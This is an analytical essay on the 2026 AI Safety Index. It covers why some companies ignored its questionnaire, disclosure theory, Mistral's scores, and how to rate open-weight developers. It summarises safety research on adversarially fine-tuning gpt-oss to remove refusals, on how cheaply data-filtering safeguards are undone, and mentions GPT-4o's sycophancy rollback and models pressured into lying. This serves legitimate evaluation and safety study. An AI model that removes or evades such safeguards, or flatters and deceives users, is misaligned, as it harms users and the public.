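Few outsiders get the kind of access METR had at OpenAI. Raters can learn about most of what happens inside a company only by asking, and the company can ignore the question. The four companies that ignored the Index's questionnaire in 2026 finished in the last four places, so readers may suspect that they have something to hide. In earlier editions, the link between not responding and ranking low was less clear.

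### Who has answered since 2024

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Not listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Not listed | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No | No | No |
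| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No |

The Future of Life Institute's web page on the 2024 edition mentions a survey in which companies could volunteer information, but it doesn't list who returned it. xAI may have returned it, but the record is unclear. The institute wrote in 2026 that xAI had failed to submit "for the first time since the first edition", which could mean either that xAI responded in the first year or that it didn't.

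DeepSeek has ignored three questionnaires in a row. Mistral has missed only one, but it was first included in the Index in 2026. Max Tegmark says the institute contacted Mistral repeatedly, and he told AFP, in the story on eNCA, that he was "very disappointed" to see the company come last, given Europe's record on AI safety. If he is right, a lost e-mail is unlikely to explain the silence. But the story doesn't mention when the institute wrote, whom it wrote to or whether anyone at Mistral replied.

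In summer 2025, the three companies that returned the questionnaire finished second, fourth and sixth out of seven, and one of them, Zhipu, got an F. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked first and third without returning it, then started answering six months later. In both editions since summer 2025, every company that answered has ranked above every company that didn't, in large part because those two already high-ranking companies had begun to answer.

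Companies also answer some raters and not others, so ignoring one rater is poor evidence that a company refuses to talk to all of them. Z.ai has answered the Future of Life Institute three times in a row, but Wan and colleagues list it among the companies that didn't respond to the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025. DeepSeek has never returned the institute's questionnaire, but it did respond when the Transparency Index team sent it draft scores. A company's response to the same rater can also change from year to year, as when Mistral wrote a report for the Transparency Index team in 2024 but not in 2025.

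### How silence lowers a grade

One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company returned the questionnaire. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, raising this indicator's grade from an F to an A would add about 0.07 to the company's overall score, the same as for the superintelligence petition.

Not responding can lower a company's score much more on questions that have no public answer. The clearest example is whistleblowing, the subject of 16 of the 35 questions. The Future of Life Institute used public documents and questionnaire answers to rate each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, and gave a zero wherever it had no information.

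| Company | Main evidence | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Questionnaire | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Published policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Harassment policy and questionnaire | 4.7 |
| xAI | Questionnaire from winter 2025 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Short statement on its website | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | None | 0.0 |

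Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblowing policy, yet it scored slightly higher than OpenAI, which has. This was mostly because Google DeepMind answered the questions. Mistral states on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but its score of 0.5 mostly reflects how little outsiders know about the policy. If the policy is any good, Mistral could probably have raised its score considerably by copying the text into the form.

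A company gains nothing by returning the form if it leaves the relevant section blank. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section and scored zero, which was lower than two companies that did not return the form at all. But xAI got some credit for answers it had written six months earlier, although nobody had confirmed that they were still true.

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the evidence sheet has only "No public mention". All four got an F for Risk Assessment. The grades may be right, since the domain has five other indicators, but Z.ai answered the question and still got the same grade as the companies that didn't. A company that has done no outside testing would have little reason to admit it next time.

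The questionnaire also asks about companies' internal use of models, which outsiders can barely observe. OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests finished after broad internal use had begun, while Meta's finished before, according to its entry. (The institute's summary lists only OpenAI as disclosing this, but the evidence sheet has an entry for both.) The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are "Not specified", although both companies returned the questionnaire. A company can therefore respond and still be silent on individual questions, which a single yes or no for each company does not show.

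The reviewers disagreed about whether missing evidence on governance should count against a company, and some gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation. The institute comments that a lack of reported incidents doesn't demonstrate robust accountability, which is surely right for companies that get little press coverage. But it doesn't follow that the companies treat whistleblowers badly. Reviewers could write in a comment that they didn't know, but the grading form had no grade for this, and its instructions were to pick a letter for every company. An F for Risk Assessment is described as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which puts a company that has shown nothing in the same category as one known to be dangerous.

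### Why economists expect silence to mean bad news

A well-known argument supports reviewers who count silence against a company. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers for free. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie. They concluded that sceptical buyers will assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet, so almost every seller will speak.

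Suppose five companies have true safety levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, and the public judges each silent company by the average of all the silent ones.

| Step | Levels of the silent companies | Level the public assumes | Companies that now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | None |

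The best companies answer first because they have the most to gain. This lowers the average quality of the companies that are still silent, so the next best company is better off answering too. The process repeats until only the worst company is silent, and everyone knows it is silent because it is the worst.

The argument depends on several conditions, the first being that disclosure has no downside for the company. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) shows what happens when it does. If disclosing harms each company as much as losing 15 points would, the companies at 90, 70 and 50 still disclose. The company at 30 doesn't, because it would gain only 10 points by separating itself from the company at 10. The public then rates both at 20, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Silent companies are still worse on average, but silence no longer identifies the worst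 one.

Answering the institute's questionnaire takes staff time and carries legal risk, and this burden probably weighs more on a small company than on a large one. If the company at 50 were small and the burden of answering were equal to losing 25 points, it would also decline to answer, and the public would group it with two much less safe companies.

The argument also depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, as the theory predicts. But many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so hiding a low number often benefited the player who hid it. In *The Impact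 of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) found something similar in American supermarkets. When nutrition labels became compulsory, the salad dressings with the most fat lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about dressings without a label.

The Index partly solves this problem by counting a missing policy as a zero in the grade, so readers don't have to draw the conclusion themselves. But this doesn't help people who never look at the Index. A business that picks Mistral because it wants to run a model on its own servers may not know or care that Mistral ignored a questionnaire. If most of Mistral's customers are like that, the company loses little by staying silent, whether its practices are good or bad.

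Finally, everyone must believe that the company has the information. Otherwise, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. This is hardly a problem for most of the questionnaire. Mistral knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy and whether it paid anyone to test its models. It might not know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, if it never checked. But failing to check is itself a safety problem, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for an AI developer than for an ordinary seller.

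The theory also assumes that companies don't lie, but the institute can't verify their answers. A company with weak practices could give reassuring answers, so a returned questionnaire is weaker evidence of good practices than the theory implies.

A company's silence is some evidence that its safety practices are weaker, but not much. It is stronger evidence on questions the company could answer truthfully in a minute, such as whether it has commissioned outside tests, than on questions that would require weeks of work and a legal review.

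The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough check of this, at least for openness. In 2025, the companies that sent no report scored about half as high as those that did. Wan and colleagues then compared the two groups on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released a model's weights or published a log of changes. Sending a report does little to raise a company's score on these. Companies that sent reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, about three-quarters as much.

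Companies that didn't respond were less open even where not responding couldn't lower their scores, but that gap was proportionally only about half as large as the gap in total scores. The rest of the gap in total scores may come from information they didn't supply. Six indicators and 13 companies are too few for a more exact estimate. Individual companies also vary a great deal. Anthropic sent no report but still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all sent one.

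### Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, Meta and xAI

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are both Chinese open-weight developers with no published safety framework, so they make a fairly close comparison. Only Z.ai answered the questionnaire, yet their scores differed by 0.01.

Answering can still help a company's score, despite the near tie. Z.ai left out the longest section and reported bad news on outside testing, so its answers gave reviewers little to reward. Alibaba Cloud had a public code of ethics that mentions whistleblowing, and it got a D- for Governance and Accountability where Z.ai got an F. In this case, the content of the evidence mattered more than whether the company had returned the questionnaire. But credit for taking part could be worth up to 0.07 with equal weights, so Alibaba Cloud might well have finished ahead if it had returned a questionnaire as incomplete as Z.ai's.

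The changes in Meta's and xAI's scores look like better evidence that answering the questionnaire matters. Meta returned the questionnaire in 2026 after ignoring the previous two, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI stopped answering, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

But a lot else changed at both companies. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and released its Muse Spark model with a long report on internal and outside tests. Reviewers also noticed a change in attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after Meta reshuffled its leadership. Answering the questionnaire probably did help, because Meta's answers provided some of the evidence on its whistleblowing policy, including the news that it was drafting new procedures for reporting catastrophic risks. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much of the 0.22 came from those answers.

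xAI's score fell by 0.52. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, the loss of credit for taking part would explain about 0.07 of that. Reviewers also had the sexual images made with Grok to consider, and the institute had just added an indicator for serious incidents. They criticised xAI's newer model for regressing as well. xAI may have chosen not to answer because its news was getting worse, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. But SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, two months before the questionnaire went out, and the person who used to fill it in may have left or changed jobs. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

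### How much Mistral could have gained

Nobody knows what Mistral would have written, but the published scores limit how much it could have gained. Answers would help most in Risk Assessment and in Governance and Accountability, and Mistral got an F in both. If its answers had been good enough to match Meta's D+ in each domain, it would have scored 1.3 in each.

An F covers any score from 0 to just under 0.7, so each of the two domain scores would rise by between 0.6 and 1.3. The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so Mistral's would rise by between 0.20 and 0.43, from 0.33 to between 0.53 and 0.76. If the answers had also raised its Safety Frameworks score to 1.3, its overall score would be between 0.63 and 0.98.

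The lower ends of these ranges are a little too low. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. Its D- for Information Sharing accounts for at least 0.7 of that, so the five Fs add up to no more than about 1.28 and can't all have been close to 0.7.

| Case | Mistral's overall score | Possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.33 | 9th |
| D+ in Risk Assessment and in Governance and Accountability | 0.55 to 0.76 | 7th or 8th |
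| D+ in Safety Frameworks as well | 0.77 to 0.98 | 5th to 7th |

Mistral would overtake DeepSeek in either case and might overtake xAI, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but it would still be far behind Meta, which scored 1.32. With a full 0.07 added for taking part, Mistral's most generous result would be 1.05, a D.

Both cases are also optimistic. Z.ai answered the questionnaire and got an F in the same two domains. Answering can't substitute for a safety framework that a company has never published, and a description of internal practice would be unlikely to score as well as Meta's detailed document. Mistral may have lost a place or two by not answering, but that can hardly explain why it ranked near the bottom.

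### Other ways to score a missing answer

Other raters have dealt with this problem for longer. CDP, a non-profit that asks companies about their environmental impact, grades those that answer from A to D-. It reserves the F for companies that don't answer or provide too little to evaluate, and explains that an F doesn't mean a company has failed at environmental stewardship. A company with a poor record therefore gets a better grade by admitting it than by staying silent. Z.ai had no such incentive when it admitted to having no outside tests. The drawback is that most people who see an F will assume the company failed.

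In the AI Safety Index, an F can mean that a company did badly or that there was little evidence to grade. xAI's F for Current Harms follows reports of serious harm, while Mistral's F for Risk Assessment mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

Reed College in Oregon stopped returning the survey for the U.S. News & World Report college rankings in 1995, and the magazine has since tried several ways of ranking it without the answers. Colin Diver, a later president of Reed, described what happened in *Is There Life After Rankings?* (2005). The magazine first gave Reed the lowest possible value for every missing item, and Reed dropped from the second quartile to the bottom one in a year, although its teaching had not changed. After protests, the magazine began to use published figures, which usually put Reed back in the second quartile. Diver complained that much of the necessary data was unpublished,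 so readers could only guess how the editors had filled the gaps. In 2019 Reed's own magazine reported that statistics students had reconstructed the formula and estimated that Reed should have ranked 38th among liberal arts colleges, not 90th, where U.S. News had put it.

Reed is a useful warning because the missing facts were ordinary ones about a college that was doing well. But Reed could point to good results that the magazine had left out, while Mistral's model has some of the worst independent test results in the Index.

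The Transparency Index team scores companies that don't respond using public information and sends them the draft, so a company that won't write a report can still correct mistakes. But the team does this only for companies it considers especially important. Of the 23 it contacted in 2025, it left ten without a score. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined and received no score, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 out of 100. Reasons for declining varied, and one company said its team was too busy. If companies can stay out of a ranking by not responding, those with the most to hide have a good reason not to respond.

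The Future of Life Institute could combine the better parts of these methods. It already grades every company it selects, so a company can't avoid a grade by not responding. It could add a mark for "no evidence" and publish a range for each company, calculating the low end by counting every gap as a failure and the high end by assuming a reasonable answer. Readers would see how much of a low grade depends on silence. Mistral's range would be fairly wide, but almost all of it would be below a D.

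### What companies now have to publish

Raters have had to rely on questionnaires partly because the law required so little. That is changing, but mostly for large companies. California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of both laws, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice. The table lists the main rules beside the subjects that raters ask about.

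| Subject | What the rules require | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California and New York require large developers to publish one | Yes |
| Tests for catastrophic risk | California and New York require a summary of the assessments and results when a company releases a new model | Yes |
| Outside testing | The same summary must cover how far outsiders took part | Yes |
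| Internal use | California requires regular summaries of risk assessments for a state office | No |
| Whistleblowing | California requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates for the person who reports and protection from retaliation | No |
| Serious incidents | Companies must tell the authorities within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not routinely |
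| Training data | The EU requires a public summary | Yes |

The EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, according to Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code of practice. Most of the documentation goes to regulators or to businesses that build on the model, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing it. The main exception is a summary of training data, which developers must publish whether or not they have signed the code. Since August 2026, regulators have been able to penalize companies for breaking the rules. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise transparency scores, because they matched their questions on training data to the official template.

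A company can comply with all of this and still leave most of the institute's questionnaire blank. California requires large developers to set up a whistleblowing channel, but a company can keep the policy private and so get a zero from the institute. It has to describe how far outsiders took part in its tests, but it doesn't have to reveal how much it paid them or whether it could stop them from publishing. It also doesn't have to tell the public whether the tests finished before its own staff began using the model. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, with a redacted report for the public, but only from 2028.

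Whether a company has to disclose something also depends on the legal thresholds. xAI is almost certainly large enough for the Californian rules, so it has to publish some of the facts that it no longer volunteers. A smaller company, or one that trains its models cheaply, may fall below the thresholds, so raters will need to check which rules apply before they interpret a gap. A company that leaves out something it is legally required to publish may have broken the law, and a rater can mark it down without guessing at its motives. If no law applies, the rater still has to decide how much to read into the company's silence.

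## Whether open-weight and closed developers can share one framework

Mistral's complaint that the Index penalizes open models is about the indicators, not the marks that any company, open or closed, can lose by ignoring a questionnaire. Most of the 37 indicators cover work that a developer does inside the company or before release, which publishing the weights doesn't prevent. A few assume that the developer still controls the model after release, and parts of two others give credit for openness.

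| What the indicator assumes | Examples | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about release | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release; legal structure; whistleblowing policy | None, since the developer can do all of this anyway |
| The developer still controls the model | Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarks; publishing a model's standing instructions; rollback, which is part of the evidence on serious incidents; controlling access, which is part of Risk Treatment | The developer can do these things reliably only on its own servers |
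| Openness is valuable | Letting people run the model privately, which is part of User Privacy; giving outside researchers access | The developer gets credit |

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll a faulty model back to an earlier version worldwide at short notice, and that it did so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The evidence sheet lists a similar answer under Alibaba Cloud, describing a tested ability to restore an earlier version globally within 12 hours. Alibaba Cloud returned no questionnaire, so the answer probably came from Z.ai, whose incident response the institute praises. If so, "globally" can only mean on Z.ai's own servers, because it can't replace the copies people have downloaded.

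Rollback still matters for open-weight developers. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai all run their own chatbots, and a rater can fairly ask what they would do if one went wrong.

The indicator on fine-tuning fits open-weight developers much less well. The institute distinguishes between fine-tuning on a company's own platform, where the company's filters keep working, and publishing the weights, which lets users disable the protections unless the company has made them tamper-resistant. In almost identical entries, the institute reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral each released their strongest model without tamper-resistant safeguards. The other six companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. One of them, Alibaba Cloud, publishes many Qwen models but not Qwen 3.5 Max, so it counts as a closed developer on this indicator. If a company says nothing about its release policy, the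 institute assumes that the public has no access to the weights, which works in the company's favour.

The same release earns credit under User Privacy, which considers whether people can run a company's strongest model on their own machines. DeepSeek and Z.ai get a yes. (Meta gets one too, although the fine-tuning sheet says that it protects its frontier weights. Mistral's entry is unclear.)

The Index may even favour open-weight developers on serious incidents. OpenAI's record includes a mass shooting in Canada by someone who had used ChatGPT, and 12 employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations beforehand. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, no employee would have seen the conversations, and the shooting might not appear on the developer's record. The only incident listed for Mistral is a theft of its source code and training data.

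### How much openness costs Mistral

Nobody outside the panel can calculate exactly how much publishing its models lowered Mistral's score, but assuming equal weights for the domains, and for the indicators within each domain, gives a rough estimate. The fine-tuning indicator, one of nine in one of six domains, would then make up 1/54 of the overall score. Raising Mistral's grade on it from an F to an A would add 4.0 / 54, or about 0.07, to its overall score.

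Full marks would be generous, since Mistral hasn't protected its safeguards. A rater could instead treat the indicator as inapplicable and average the other eight. That would add less than 0.02, because Mistral's average on those is low too.

| Change to Mistral's grades | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Leave out the fine-tuning indicator | 0.34 at most |
| Full marks for fine-tuning | 0.40 |
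| Z.ai's C- for all of Current Harms | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Full marks for everything listed above that assumes control | 0.64 at most |

The last row counts rollback as half of the indicator on serious incidents and access control as a third of Risk Treatment, and it assumes Mistral currently gets no marks for any of the items. Even so, 0.64 is still an F. The last two changes would take Mistral past DeepSeek's published score of 0.47, but DeepSeek also publishes its weights and would gain from similar changes.

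The credit for private hosting offsets some of the penalty for publishing the weights. If it makes up half of the User Privacy indicator, it adds at most 0.04, which leaves a net penalty of about 0.04.

A reviewer who considered publishing weights reckless could have penalized Mistral much more heavily, perhaps by failing it for the whole domain. But Z.ai also published its weights and got a C- for Current Harms, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which kept its strongest model closed. Z.ai also ranked above xAI, a closed developer, overall.

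The three companies that publish their strongest models average 0.56, and the other six average 1.63. The fine-tuning indicator can't explain a gap of more than one point. The three companies all got an F in Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability, where very few of the indicators depend on how a company releases its models.

### Refusal tests on a model that customers will change

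Testing Mistral's models without the controls that customers add may or may not be unfair, depending on the customer. The test measures the behaviour a small business gets if it installs a model unchanged, but a bank that adds its own filters gets something safer.

Refusal tests understate the risk of deliberate misuse of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it. One test asked long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private version to comply and to be as capable as possible in biology. That version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent, which a refusal test would not have shown.

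A filter can block instructions for making a bomb, but some of the Index's benchmarks also measure faults that customers can't easily filter out, such as overconfidence. One tests whether people can pressure a model into lying, and another compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Mistral Large 3 did worst of the eight tested models on both.

DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish models for other people to adapt, yet their models refused about twice as many of the harmful requests in AIR-Bench as Mistral's did. Open-weight developers can evidently build in strong refusals. Mistral's customers may well prefer fewer refusals, but in that case its low score results from its own choice rather than from the release format.

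A fairer rating would include two results for each open-weight model, one for the model as downloaded and one with the developer's recommended tools, such as Mistral's Shieldstral filter. The second result should probably count for less, because an attacker can leave the filter off. It would still show an honest customer how safe the model can be in ordinary use, which the Index's current tests do not.

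### A release that nobody can undo

The main argument for holding open-weight developers to a strict standard is that a release is permanent. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, writes in *Beyond the binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using the old one.

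Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. CFG cites research in which fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose had this effect, and says standard tests often miss it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to answer fewer questions about drug doses might therefore make it less safe in some other way without noticing.

On this argument, the fine-tuning indicator isn't biased. Some users will predictably remove the safeguards from a published model, so a developer that publishes one accepts that risk. If the institute dropped the indicator for open-weight developers, it would excuse them from the most obvious consequence of their own decision. The principle that whoever controls a risk should answer for it doesn't excuse Mistral either, because Mistral had full control of the model and chose to release it, even though customers control their own copies afterward.

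### What a new model adds to the danger

Defenders of open release reply that the danger depends on what a model adds to those already available. If people can already download a model just as useful to an attacker, one more makes little difference, and a strict standard would mostly keep the model from honest users. OpenAI reasoned partly this way about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

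The gap between open-weight and closed models is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A year earlier, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of six to twelve months. These estimates use different methods, but the gap has probably narrowed.

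Kimi is therefore the strongest downloadable model, so by this reasoning Mistral's releases add fairly little. Mistral may even be in the Index only because of the rule that Europe must be represented, since the institute doesn't say whether Mistral's models were strong enough to qualify without it. If they weren't, the institute has judged a weaker developer by standards meant for the strongest. Ranking last of nine would also not mean Mistral is last in the industry, because the institute had no similar reason to include weaker American or Chinese developers.

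But a company has to test a model to find out what danger it adds. Mistral's models may well add little, but Mistral has not published any evidence of this. CFG noted in 2025 that the company had published a framework for moderating what users type, "without further capability testing".

Small increases in danger can also accumulate. Suppose each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than any already available. No single release would look alarming, but after twenty, people could download a model that nobody would have agreed to release in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

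The narrow gap between open and closed models is also a reason to be strict about the most capable open-weight models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. If Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear in late 2026, or somewhat later because Mythos was unusually strong. A sensible standard would be lenient with developers whose models are well behind what people can already download, and strict with those whose models are about to overtake it.

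### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

An open-weight developer can do serious safety work before release, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a detailed example. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether attackers could train the model to reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's own framework, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

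OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using its own best methods to produce versions as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It never released these versions. It compared them with o3, a closed model it had already judged below High, and with open-weight models from other companies.

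| Area | Tests | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | Four, including finding errors in laboratory procedures | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the other three |
| Biology, with the non-profit SecureBio | Four | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking contests | Professional-level problems | Slightly better than the unaltered model, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
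| Simulated networks | Five | Solved none without hints, like every other model tested |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model had already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

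OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways it might have underestimated the danger, such as its small training sets. But it didn't give rival models the same special training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was available. The result's main weakness today is its age. OpenAI now treats its closed model GPT-5.5 as High for both biology and cybersecurity, according to the Index's evidence sheets. A developer that ran the same tests on an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier might get a much less reassuring result.

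The Index has no indicator for tests like these, although reviewers could give credit for them under Risk Assessment. They did credit the leading companies for testing versions of their models that don't refuse requests. But the Index covers each company's flagship model, and gpt-oss isn't OpenAI's flagship. The evidence sheet mentions it only as a model whose weights OpenAI has released. The reviewers therefore graded little of OpenAI's best-documented work on open release.

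### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch on the same amount of text, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

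The filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms, and about 92 per cent passed without further review. In the fuller version, a small classifier then read the rest to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology, and this used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught.

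The filtered models did poorly on a public test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but matched the unfiltered model on everything else. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens (small pieces of text), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood every attack.

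OpenAI had much less success with a milder filter, which roughly halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. A model can presumably learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it, so a filter probably has to remove nearly all of them to have much effect.

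Even a thorough filter is cheap to defeat. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call the protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem in AI safety". The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is far more durable than earlier safeguards, but they estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming that the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it.

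Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some without viral proteins and measured how well each predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. The filter therefore worked as intended, and it worked better on larger models. But further training restored the lost ability, and even for the largest model it cost about $80. These models are specialised, so the figure may not apply to a chatbot many times their size, but the cost did rise with size.

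Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer approach, in which developers confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and remove that part before release. A company that wants to publish its weights could then publish the reduced model and give the full one to trusted biologists.

Given this research, the phrase "no tamper-resistant safeguards" in the Index is less damning than it sounds, because no open-weight developer can yet offer safeguards that reliably survive tampering. Developers can still filter their data, as many already do, and they can test how long the protection lasts and publish the results. The institute's entries don't distinguish a company that has tried all of this from one that has tried nothing. An indicator based on what a developer has done to make tampering harder, and how it has tested the result, would be more informative and fairer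 to open-weight developers.

### An earlier dispute over scoring open developers

EleutherAI criticised developer ratings before it worked on *Deep Ignorance*, objecting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index after the first edition came out in October 2023. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises EleutherAI's argument that scores can lead people to see transparency as a goal in itself instead of a way to achieve other values, such as accountability.

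The Transparency Index had itself called transparency a precondition for accountability, so the two sides largely agreed on its purpose but differed over whether a score out of 100 would help. Some of the index's questions also suited closed developers better. The 2023 edition checked whether companies disclosed how many people used a model, which sectors it affected and how users could seek redress. A company that serves a model from its own computers can count its users, but one that publishes the weights cannot know who is running a copy. In practice this did little harm to open developers, because none of the ten companies disclosed much about these matters and the open models scored better overall.

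Bommasani and colleagues collected reports from developers in 2024, which let each company explain an unusual case, and rewrote most of the questions in 2025. Neither change settles EleutherAI's objection, which applies to any score, however good the questions are.

The objection is useful for the AI Safety Index because rollback, monitoring and access control are also only ways to limit harm. An open-weight developer that can't withdraw a model may be able to limit harm in another way, such as by testing it longer or releasing a weaker version first. A rater who marks the developer down for having no rollback, without asking what it does instead, mistakes one way of limiting harm for the goal itself.

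A rating that gave more credit for openness wouldn't necessarily help Mistral. On the day Mistral Large 3 came out, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused the company of "open-washing", or presenting a model as more open than it is. Mistral had released the weights but kept the training data secret, shortly after signing a letter in favour of open data. Liesenfeld preferred Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers also give access to the data.

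Outsiders can test the weights in many ways, so Liesenfeld goes too far in also claiming that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. But without that documentation, they can't easily tell whether the model had already seen the test questions in training, or whether Mistral had filtered out dangerous material. Knowing about the filtering matters for safety because it is the most durable known protection for open-weight models. If Mistral used it, the company could say so without publishing the data.

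### One table, two tables or a common core

The institute currently puts all nine companies in one table. This suits a government or business that has to choose between open and closed models. People harmed by a model also won't care how its developer released it. But the grade combines the quality of a company's safety work with a judgement about its release policy, and readers can't separate the two.

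The institute could instead publish one table for open-weight developers and another for closed ones. Mistral would then be ranked only against companies that face similar problems. But the open-weight table would contain only three companies, with Z.ai first at D- and Mistral still last. Separate tables would not change the grades, because the Index uses absolute standards. If the institute set easier standards for open-weight developers, a closed developer with poor grades could improve them by publishing its weights, which might make the world less safe.

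Some companies would also be hard to assign to one table. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba Cloud keep their strongest models closed but publish the weights of others. Mistral keeps Medium 3 closed but publishes the weights of larger models.

A shared core set of questions avoids most of these problems. Every company would answer the same questions about governance, whistleblowing and testing before release. Where the method of release matters, the institute would ask every company for the same result but accept different evidence of it.

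| Question for every developer | Evidence for a closed model | Evidence for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How much could it help a skilled attacker? | Attempts to get past the filters on the developer's servers | Tests of versions altered to be as dangerous as possible |
| What keeps the safeguards in place? | Protection of the weights against theft | Filtered training data, with a test of how long the protection lasts |
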